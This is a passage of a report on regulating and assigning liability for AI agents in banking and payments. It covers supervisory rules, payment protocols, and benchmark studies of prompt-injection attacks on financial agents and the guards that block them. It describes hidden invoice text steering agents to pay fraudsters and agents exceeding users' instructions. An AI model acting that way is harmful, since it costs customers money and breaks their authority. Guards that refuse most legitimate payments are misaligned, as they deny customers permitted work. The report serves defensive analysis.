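The framework also leaves out state-chartered banks, which other federal agencies supervise alongside the states. The FDIC, which supervises many of them, has requested information on its technology examinations. Until the agencies settle on a shared approach, two similar banks with different supervisors may face different questions about the same agent.

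### Singapore: named people first, detailed controls later

Singapore's new guidelines go further than the American documents because they address institutions directly and set dates. MAS issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover agents.

They take effect in two phases. By 7 October 2027, institutions should have made the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risks. They should also have a way to identify their AI systems and assess how much harm each could do. By 7 October 2028, they should meet the expectations on testing, human oversight, cybersecurity and other controls, and have enough skilled staff to run them. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the responsibility for third-party AI is also part of the second phase. A bank's existing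 duties for outsourced services continue in the meantime, so it would be unwise to assume it has no responsibility for third-party AI until then.

The Straits Times reports that an institution must also keep an inventory of its AI, which should include each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. The bank would have to name someone for the payment-repair agent in the first phase, a year before MAS expects the full set of controls. This order is sensible if that person uses the year to build the controls, but less fair if the bank gives them no budget.

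MAS asks for less when the AI poses little risk. Basic rules, such as not entering confidential information, are enough for AI that proofreads emails or summarises internal meeting notes. An institution doesn't need a new AI committee if its existing committees can do the work. This spares small firms some bureaucracy, though an existing committee may have nobody who understands agents.

The guidelines are not law, so MAS can't fine a bank just for departing from them. But MAS considers how well an institution follows its guidelines when it assesses the institution's risk, which gives banks a strong reason to comply. SAFR, MAS's white paper on runtime checks, is optional. MAS left some questions about agents open and plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful, according to The Business Times. Banks will be preparing for the first deadline while MAS is still deciding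 what guidance on agents to add.

### United Kingdom and European Union: older laws that already apply

British law holds individual managers accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

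At a large British bank, the head of supplier payments would probably not be a senior manager under the regime. Responsibility would more likely reach the chief operations officer, whose regulated role covers internal operations and technology. Losing €18,400 to a fraud isn't by itself a breach, so the officer wouldn't face a penalty for one bad payment. The regulator would be more interested if the bank had let an agent change account numbers for a year without testing it and had ignored warnings from its own auditors.

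This approach limits how much blame falls on junior staff, because a senior manager can't escape responsibility by delegating work to them or to software. The officer isn't exempt either, as the regime's conduct rules require most staff to act with skill and care. But the law doesn't define what counts as reasonable steps when an agent is involved. A manager has a good defence after approving broad testing, a payment cap and independent checks, and a weak one after only accepting a vendor's assurance. Most cases will fall between the two.

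In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It makes the management body, usually the board, ultimately responsible for a financial firm's technology risk. A firm that uses an outside technology provider remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, and its contract with the provider must include certain protections, such as help after an incident. An agent is software, so a bank has to manage it under DORA along with its other systems, even though the act was not written with agents in mind.

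The EU's AI Act is more specific about human oversight, but covers fewer financial agents. For high-risk systems, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the OCC's test, but will be legally binding.

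The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026 to systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The payment-repair agent will probably fall outside these duties, though it could lose more money in an afternoon than a lending agent could. The OCC's approach would handle this difference better because it starts from consequences.

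### What binds and what only guides

The FSB's final guidance is not binding, but it may influence the national supervisors that set rules. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* expects this influence because the June draft gathers practices that major regulators already support, and describes the draft as consistent with DORA and the AI Act. The final October version is firmer about agents than the draft. It calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval, according to CNA, but each firm still chooses the triggers.

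The documents compare as follows:

| Document | Legal force | Who answers | What remains unclear for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable | Left to each bank's policies | Everything, because it excludes them |
| OCC framework | None for banks, but guides examiners | The people whom the bank makes accountable | Which controls are enough for each tier |
| FINRA oversight report | None, but the supervision rule binds | The broker | What adequate supervision of an agent looks like |
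| MAS guidelines | Not law, but affect how MAS rates a firm | The board, senior management and people named in the inventory | What further guidance will follow the 2027 consultation |
| UK senior managers regime | Binding | The senior manager for the area | Which steps are reasonable |
| DORA | Binding | The management body | How its technology rules apply to an agent's own choices |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | The user organisation and the provider | Little for high-risk agents, but most payment agents fall outside these duties |
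| FSB sound practices | None | The institution and its staff | Where to set approval triggers |

Most of the binding laws don't mention agents, and most of the documents that discuss agents in detail are optional. A bank can therefore be certain that it is responsible for its agent without knowing what it has to do. The senior managers regime and DORA settle much of the question of responsibility, but the head of supplier payments can't learn from either whether one officer is enough.

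### Flexible principles or specific rules?

Large financial firms mostly want supervisors to keep to principles. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents such firms, told the FSB in July that the FSB's practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. It asked for a proportionate approach that doesn't depend on the technology, and welcomed the FSB's recognition that avoiding AI also has risks. For example, a bank that refuses to use AI against fraud may lose more money than one whose fraud agent makes occasional mistakes.

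The FSB's experience supports the industry's argument for flexibility, though the industry would say the same about most rules because flexibility also lowers its costs. The FSB suggested treating agents as synthetic employees in June but had changed its position by October. If a regulator had made the suggestion a legal requirement, banks might still be adapting their personnel systems to a rule the FSB no longer supported. Guidance on agents can become outdated quickly, which is why the OCC expects to update its framework regularly. Principles also suit the variety of agents, because a rule strict enough for an agent that pays invoices would be too strict for one that summarises meetings.

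One argument for specific rules is that without them, banks may not know what their examiners want. The American Banker article points out that guidance can act like a rule even if it isn't called one. The US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, found that the Federal Reserve's 2011 model-risk guidance was legally a rule for the purposes of congressional review. If banks will in effect have to meet a standard anyway, it is fairer to publish it than to let each bank discover it during an inspection. A large bank can hire specialists to guess what supervisors expect, but a small one may have to follow its vendor's advice.

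Specific rules can also protect the people who operate the controls. A payments officer who wants more time to verify new account numbers by phone has a stronger argument if a rule requires those calls than if a principle requires "appropriate" oversight. Without such a rule, competition weakens the officer's case, because a bank that checks every new account number pays its suppliers more slowly than one that trusts its agent.

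A rule that requires a phone call for every new account number would stop a bank from using a safer method if one became available. A better rule would require confirmation from a source that the message proposing the change couldn't have influenced. That rule would have required the officer to check the €18,400 payment against something other than the email, whatever model the agent used.

Even a well-written rule needs an examiner's judgement. A bank could technically comply with a segregation-of-duties rule by using two copies of the same agent, and only an examiner who understood the rule's purpose would object.

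Specific rules work best for requirements that depend least on how a model works, such as a named owner with the power to stop the agent, a separate identity for each agent, independent confirmation of new payment details and records that outsiders can check. Supervisors can leave test methods and alert thresholds to principles, because the right choices vary between agents and change quickly. MAS partly follows this division, setting dates and requiring an inventory while letting each institution match its controls to its risks. The American framework better explains which agents deserve the most attention, but it would need some enforceable minimums to help an officer whose bank sends 60 cases a day and allows time for 48.

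## What happens when a customer's agent enters an account or makes a payment?

A bank can name an owner for its own payment-repair agent, limit its tokens and switch it off, but it has none of these controls over an assistant that a customer installs on a phone. If the customer gives the assistant their banking password, the assistant logs in, and the bank's systems record the login as an ordinary visit by the customer.

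An agent with the customer's password can do everything the customer can do online. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that such an agent also defeats multi-factor authentication, which adds a second check such as a texted code. The customer can pass the code to the agent. To the bank, a thief with the same password and code would look no different. Typing and mouse movements may reveal that software is using the account, but not whether the customer sent it. South notes that an agent bypasses the controls on the bank's programming interfaces when it operates the website as a person would.

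### What US banks found in October 2026

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that several large US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had handed over their logins. Some agents tried to do more than their users wanted, and banks struggled to distinguish between people, authorised agents and rogue agents, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*.

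A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using a customer's login, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The source also cautioned against automatically calling this activity unauthorised when the customer shared the login voluntarily. Neither news organisation confirmed that any customer had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

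Both accounts could be right, because a bank cannot count the agents it mistakes for customers. Even the number of blocked attempts is uncertain. The broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week according to the National Law Review, but dozens of times a week according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Both figures are small for a firm with millions of clients.

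The National Law Review and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describe the restrictions:

| Institution | Position on outside agents | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't let them log in as the customer or move money | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Doesn't let them log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved providers |
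| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that can read data but not move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking them | No agent access reported |
| Bank of America | Restricts their access to accounts | Authorised services can read balances |
| Wells Fargo | Permits them at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November | Access that the bank can limit or end at any time |

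### Security, competition and customer choice

The banks have a strong security argument on passwords. An agent may exceed a spending limit or change a payee, and a criminal's program may pose as a customer's assistant. The National Law Review attributes the sudden urgency to Meta's launch of Muse, a personal assistant, several weeks before the restrictions.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move idle money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, according to the National Law Review. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of about $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own tool for moving idle cash, and Schwab is rolling out its own assistant, according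 to PYMNTS.

In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks argues for customer choice. He says most of the activity Axios described came from customers sharing their logins, not from cyberattacks. He wants banks to support agents that customers direct, and cites American Express, whose customers can connect their accounts to Muse and then limit or withdraw its access. But he also calls read-only access a sensible interim step and treats permission to move money as a separate category of risk.

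The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. A bank can reasonably block agents from logging in with a customer's password, but if it offers no safer way in, the block helps the bank keep deposits as well as protecting customers. A fair test of a bank's motives would be whether a bank that lets its own assistant move a customer's savings eventually gives outside agents a controlled way to do the same.

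US law doesn't yet require banks to share account data with third parties that a customer authorises. A 2024 open banking rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance, would have required them to do so without charging fees, but a court blocked its enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative.

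### Three ways into an account

The options differ in what they tell the bank and what they let the agent do:

| Way in | What the bank knows | What the agent can do | How the customer can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Somebody entered the right password | Anything the customer can do online | Change the password and disconnect any approved devices |
| Read-only data connection | Which service is asking and which customer agreed | Read the permitted data | Withdraw the service's permission |
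| Credential made for the agent | Which agent is asking, for whom and within what limits | Whatever its limits allow, which may include payments | Cancel that credential |

A read-only connection prevents the agent from making payments, but not from misusing what it reads. A bank statement can reveal a customer's salary, medical appointments and home address, and a hidden instruction could cause the agent to send this information elsewhere. The bank also has to set the limits on access itself. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, but IBTimes UK notes that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself.

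Institutions can give a customer's agent its own credential, using the same token delegation they use internally. The broker Robinhood already offers accounts for agents. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these accounts isolate the agent's funds, set limits and include a kill switch, but leave the risk with the customer. If a customer puts $300 into such an account and the agent can't draw on other money, a mistake can cost the customer at most $300.

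Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. An accurate signal would help a bank distinguish agents from people, but the bank would still need proof that the customer had authorised the agent and of what the agent was authorised to do.

### One purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

An agent that shops with a customer's card doesn't need to enter the bank account, but the shop and the card's issuer still want evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of several designs for providing that evidence. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* also lists one from the crypto company Coinbase and another from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo.

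AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what somebody has authorised. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a black carry-on suitcase under $150. In the version that Google published in September 2025, a card purchase with the customer present works roughly like this:

1. The agent finds a suitcase for $140 and asks the shop for an offer.
2. The shop draws up a cart with the item, price, delivery details and refund terms. It signs the cart, which commits it to selling on those terms.
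3. The customer's device shows the cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The customer approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs with a private key that the agent never holds.
4. The signature covers digests of the cart and the payment details, so a later change to the price or the shop would show.
5. The shop's payment processor obtains a payment credential from the customer's wallet provider, usually a token that stands in for the card number.
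6. The card network and issuer can receive a separate payment mandate, which tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The issuer can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the customer for another check.
7. After the payment, a receipt goes back through the shop to the agent and the customer.

If the customer later disputes the purchase, the mandate shows what they approved and the receipt shows what they paid.

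The customer may instead want the agent to buy the suitcase overnight if the price falls. In that case, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It describes the kind of product wanted, sets conditions such as a price limit, has an expiry date, and includes the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language. The customer never sees the final cart, so their signature covers the limits and the agent chooses the suitcase. Existing rules are harder to apply here. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out that identity checks, dispute procedures and fraud models all assume that a person starts the payment.

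### How Visa's and Mastercard's systems differ

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop tell a recognised shopping agent from a malicious bot. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. Each signature covers the site, the time, whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a number that works only once, so a thief can't copy the signature and use it at another shop.

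According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa also requires companies that offer these agents to register with it, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records of each transaction.

Mastercard's Agent Pay builds more of the control into the payment credential. Mastercard registers the agent and issues an "agentic token", a substitute for the card number that works for that agent within the permissions the customer gave. The issuer can then see that an agent is making the payment. A copied token would also be much less useful to a thief than a card number.

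The designs overlap, and one purchase could use several of them. For example, the agent could identify itself to the shop with Visa's protocol and carry the customer's approval in an AP2 mandate. But these designs were all built mainly for shopping, so they wouldn't help a bank identify an agent that logs in with a customer's password and sends a transfer.

### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature on the suitcase cart proves that somebody used the customer's key to approve those exact contents, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the customer read the refund terms or was the person holding the phone.

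It also can't prove that the agent understood the request. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Every signature could be valid even though the ticket is practically useless. The traveller would argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider would reply that nobody had stated it.

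Blackburn and colleagues note that an agent can also produce a valid signature after its principal's own authority has changed. For example, an employee's agent might still hold a signed mandate to buy equipment after the employee has moved to another department. The shop or bank therefore has to check at the time of payment that the authority is still valid.

Signed mandates are still useful because they settle many disputes about what the customer approved. A smaller dispute remains about what the customer meant, and the AP2 restatement may help resolve it if the customer reads the restatement before signing.

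### Singapore's "know your agent" protocol

On 19 November 2026, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers against giving their financial logins to AI agents, saying there was too little assurance of safety (The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). He added that many financial institutions had not yet created terms or channels for agents.

MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol in the next phase of SAFR. According to *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (Goh, 2026), an institution would use the protocol to find out who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The institution would then decide what the agent may do and give it a dedicated secure channel.

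A signed credential could supply most of this information, but an agent's reliability is harder to certify. A bank could reasonably rely on the protocol to identify who sent an agent while setting its own limit on how much the agent may spend.

MAS will also set up a controlled trial, or sandbox, in which agents manage company cash and make payments with digital money. Companies will set their agents' mandates, and the participating banks will decide which instructions to accept. Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions, which a protocol for exchanging information can't determine.

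### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Suppose an American customer gives an assistant their banking password and asks it to pay an electrician's bill of $240. In each of these invented cases, $2,400 leaves the account:

- **Misreading:** the assistant overlooks the decimal point in "$240.0" and pays the electrician ten times too much.
- **Manipulation:** hidden text in a forged invoice makes the assistant pay a fraudster.
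- **Impostor:** the "assistant" is a fake app that a criminal built to collect passwords.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. According to CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone an access device, such as a card or code, and that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

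#### The agent misreads the bill

Goodwin considers it largely settled that a customer who hands over credentials, to a human or an AI, is responsible for what follows. The customer would have to ask the electrician to return the extra $2,160.

This is less certain because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the assistant as the customer's tool, so that the customer made the transfer, or it could treat the company behind the assistant as the person who received the password. The customer probably bears the loss either way, but courts haven't ruled on this.

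Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly bear the risk of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also makes them responsible for certain errors. The regulation's list of errors includes an "incorrect" transfer. That argument looks weak here, since the bank sent exactly the amount it was told to send. Still, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says only that consumers "may be liable" and that it is uncertain how the rules apply, even though it comes from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group whose members would benefit from Goodwin's reading.

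Under the exception for withdrawn permission, if the customer tells the bank on Tuesday that the assistant may no longer make transfers, the bank could be liable for transfers the assistant makes on Wednesday. But the bank can't tell the assistant's login from the customer's, so to block the assistant it has to reset the customer's password and device registrations straight away.

#### A fraudster manipulates the agent

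Whether a transfer counts as unauthorised may depend on what the hidden text makes the assistant do. If the assistant reveals the password and the fraudster logs in, the transfer is probably unauthorised. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a closely similar case, in which a criminal hacks a merchant or lender and steals account details that a customer had shared with it. The customer is still protected despite having shared them.

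If the hidden text makes the assistant send the $2,400 itself, the fraudster never obtains the password. The bank can argue that the customer's chosen agent made the payment, even if the payment was a mistake. The customer can answer that the fraudster was really in control, as in another CFPB example, where a criminal hacks into a phone and pays from its mobile wallet. The customer's argument seems stronger when the injected text dictated the payment than when the assistant merely accepted a false invoice as genuine. No court decision in the sources settles when the customer's argument succeeds.

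#### The agent is an impostor

Customers are best protected when someone tricks them into revealing a password. Under the CFPB's guidance, they do not count as having handed over access, so the resulting transfers are unauthorised. Carelessness doesn't increase their liability.

eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out the limits. A customer who notifies the bank within two business days of learning that somebody has stolen the access device is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit usually rises to $500. Suppose the criminal takes $400 on the day the customer discovers the theft and another $2,000 a week later, before the customer calls. The calculation gives $50 + $2,000 = $2,050, but the cap reduces this to $500 and the bank bears $1,900. The bank must also show that prompt notice would have prevented the second theft. A customer who leaves an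 unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can be liable for all the later transfers that a report would have prevented.

### Can a bank's terms shift the loss?

Several banks have tried to settle the question by contract. Under JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Citi, Citizens and PNC have made similar changes, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's terms leave the customer at fault even if somebody hacks the agent.

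When an assistant simply misreads something, such terms mostly repeat what Regulation E probably says already. They are much less likely to be enforceable when a criminal is involved. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights, and the CFPB says that a contract can't restrict those rights beyond what the law provides. If a hacker stole the password from the assistant's provider and the bank relied on its terms to refuse a refund, the bank would probably lose. The terms may still discourage customers who don't know this from making a claim.

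Financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law (Hill, 2026, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. If those rules made developers pay for their agents' errors, customers could get better protection than the law gives them.

### Cards, wires and newer payment rails

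Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. Goodwin explains that a payment counts as authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the customer can still dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed.

A customer who dislikes the suitcase therefore has a reason to say the problem was with delivery or acceptance. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the customer and can use a chargeback to pass the loss to the shop's bank, which usually passes it on to the shop. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* notes that the shop can contest the chargeback if it has enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment. An AP2 mandate could supply this evidence. Card networks also promise customers zero liability for unauthorised payments, subject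 to conditions, but that doesn't settle whether an agent's bad purchase was unauthorised. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* predicts that customers and banks will classify such purchases differently.

Shops are also writing their own terms. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports that Target's terms now treat purchases by an agent as authorised by the customer. Large merchants can also shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but Goodwin doubts that small merchants have the bargaining power to do so.

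An agent's choice of payment method may change the customer's protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may use new payment systems, such as those for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. These systems may not offer the refunds that card networks do. A customer who saved $2 on a $140 suitcase this way might be unable to recover the $140 if the suitcase never arrived.

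Business customers have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, a payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the order. Goodwin applies this rule to all wire transfers, including consumers', but the boundary with the federal act is now in dispute. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes an impostor who took control of a Bank of America customer's phone and moved $106,000. The bank refused the claim because it considered the transfers to be wires outside the federal act.

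### The United Kingdom and the European Union

European and British payment law gives some outside agents a right of access to accounts that American law doesn't. A licensed payment initiation provider can start a payment from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and the bank must generally cooperate unless it has good reason to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access. An assistant whose provider holds such a licence would therefore be harder for a bank to block than Muse is in the United States. The right doesn't extend to an unlicensed assistant that logs in with the customer's password.

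Both systems also require strong customer authentication, a check using at least two independent factors, when a customer starts an electronic payment. Freshfields (2026) identifies this as a concern for agents. For an online payment, the check must normally be tied to the exact amount and payee. This works for an AP2 cart, which the customer sees before approving, but not for an agent that picks a shop while the customer is away. Some payments that the merchant initiates under an earlier agreement don't need a new check, though it is unclear how far agents can rely on this.

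If the customer approved $2,400 to the electrician in the bank's app, the payment is almost certainly authorised, and the customer has to recover the excess from the electrician. The outcome is less clear if the assistant completed the checks itself with the customer's password and code. The bank's record that it authenticated a payment doesn't by itself prove that the customer authorised it. If the payment was unauthorised, the customer normally bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK, but a grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss. It is untested whether giving a popular assistant a password is grossly negligent, and the bank's explicit warnings would strengthen its case.

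A customer who gave an agent an open-ended mandate may also be able to ask for a refund of a card payment within eight weeks. This applies if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. A $140 suitcase bought under a $150 limit wouldn't qualify, because the customer could reasonably have expected a charge of that size.

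Britain also makes banks reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The security company Callsign gives the limit as £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The scheme assumes that the customer was deceived. If the forged invoice deceives only the assistant, a bank could argue that the scheme doesn't apply, even though the customer has lost the money to the same fraud.

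The likely results for a consumer are:

| What went wrong | US bank account | US credit card | UK or EU bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | Customer | Customer in principle, often the shop in practice | Customer if they approved the payment, otherwise untested |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster | Untested | Usually the seller's side if nothing arrives | Untested if only the agent was deceived |
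| A fake agent steals the login or card details | Bank, apart from the customer's capped share | Issuer or shop | Bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |

### Claims against the agent's provider

A customer who can't recover the money from the bank or the payee may turn to the company behind the agent. Goodwin considers this dispute the least settled, because the payment statutes only divide losses between customers and financial institutions. Courts would have to look at the contract and the common law of agency, under which an agent acting with actual authority binds the principal.

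Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a customer telling an agent to buy two tickets to a particular concert, up to a set price. Tickets for the wrong night would clearly fall outside the instruction. Seats behind a pillar are harder to judge, since the customer didn't mention the view. The firm noted that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI.

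Such a case will often depend on the provider's records. Goodwin says a voice prompt or ticked box isn't enough, and the provider should record what the customer reviewed, when and under what conditions. In the electrician's case, the assistant's log could show whether the customer said "pay the bill" or "pay $240". But the provider keeps that log, so a customer who expects to rely on it should save their own copy of the instruction.

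## What evidence is there that these controls work?

The case for these controls rests mostly on reasoning about what could go wrong. Researchers have also measured how well permission limits and runtime checks work, since they can attack the same agent with and without them and count how many attacks succeed. Far fewer studies cover human approval. Most of what banks have disclosed comes from surveys and unnamed sources.

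### Attacks on financial agents

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 31 simulated financial workplaces, covering lending, insurance, payments and other business, in which an agent can change records in a database. Each model faced 856 attacks, ranging from prompt injections to messages that impersonate someone in authority. The study counted an attack as successful only if it had an observable effect on the business.

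On average, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 6.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. In the payment scenarios, success rates ranged from 6.2% to 41.1%. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so today's rates may well be lower. But an average understates what a persistent attacker can do. Yang and colleagues tried eight techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, and against Haiku 4.5 at least one technique worked on 26% of them. A fraudster who can send a bank eight different emails should expect a success rate closer to 26% than to 6.7%.

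These results describe models more than controls. In *FinHarness*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding checks, using 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases from the same benchmark. Their system scores each request and each proposed tool call for warning signs, and a second model then judges the call. They compared it with versions of three existing security tools. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

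| Check added to the agent | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, blocking anything suspicious | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |

GuardAgent and InferAct stopped nearly every attack, but they also blocked most legitimate business. Even without any checks, the agent approved only 41% of the cases it should have approved, probably too few for a bank to want to deploy it. Jia and colleagues ran each case once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences below about five percentage points. They also didn't test attackers who knew how the checks worked.

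The experiment gives good support for checking an action before it takes effect. Attacks succeeded 38.3% of the time when a strong model judged each tool call after it had run, the same as with no check, but only 17.8% of the time when the same model judged each call beforehand. Checking beforehand also reduced approvals of legitimate cases from 43.9% to 36.4%.

### What fixed permission limits add

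Many researchers test permission limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes a simulated bank account. Its banking section pairs each of 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with each of nine attacker goals, for a total of 144 combinations.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts a written policy into fixed rules that check every tool call. The most important rule lets the agent pay only someone whom the user named or who already appears in the account's history. Yu, Kim and Choi ran each test twice with a small Gemma 4 model. The rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero. With Progent, an existing system in which a model writes new permissions for each task, 5.6% succeeded.

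The agent also completed fewer tasks under the rules. With no attack under way, it completed 79.2% of its tasks without limits, 70.8% with the fixed rules and 62.5% with Progent. The test used only 16 tasks, so the effect of the fixed rules is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. The three researchers work for the company Corners and were testing their own system.

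One task the rules blocked was a legitimate payment to an account number that appeared only in the bill. The rules would treat the cleaning company's new account number the same way, whether it came from the company or from a fraudster. A payee rule of this kind can prevent the €18,400 loss, but somebody has to check every supplier that really has changed banks. The rule also can't stop a payment to the wrong known payee. In eight of the 288 runs, the agent responded to an attack by sending money to someone already in the account's history.

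Other tests found smaller benefits, mostly because their agents resisted more attacks without the controls. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) required a recorded confirmation for risky actions and restricted their contents, including the recipient. Kodathala tested a strict list of permitted payees on two 2026 models, with only 20 pairs for each condition. *SPA* (2026) controls how information moves through the agent, so that text from an untrusted source can't, for example, supply the account number for a payment.

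| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with limits | Tasks completed, without and with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Yin, banking | 4.3% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 79.7% |
| Kodathala, banking | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |
| *SPA*, banking and three other areas | 4 attacks → none | 53% → 29% |

The rows use different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the four designs. They do show that controls can still block legitimate work when their measured security benefit is small. In *SPA*, preventing four successful attacks reduced the agent's useful work by nearly half. Both of Kodathala's models resisted the standard attack without any limits in place, so the payee list's main visible effect was to block a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

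Better models still need these limits. Kodathala's models still made some tool calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked seven of them. A model that resists a published attack may also fail against a new one, and a limit outside the model doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested that advantage by assuming that the attacker had already taken over the model. The experimenters made the agent attempt the attacker's action in each of 609 pairs across four areas, including banking. Eighteen attacks, or about 3%, succeeded despite the permission limits. This test design is the most relevant one for a bank that treats its agent as untrusted software.

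How much work an agent can complete also depends on how the system enforces its limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that an existing system, CaMeL, completed only 18 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks on. The paper's own system, which always enforces its limits, completed roughly twice that share. If one strict product blocks too much of a bank's work, another may not.

### How much a score of zero is worth

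If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 15% for Kodathala's 20 pairs and about 1% for Yu and colleagues' 288 runs, though the 1% is too low because the runs reuse the same 16 tasks and nine goals and so aren't independent. If 50 of the outside messages a bank's agent reads each month contain an attack, a 1% success rate would mean one successful attack every two months on average.

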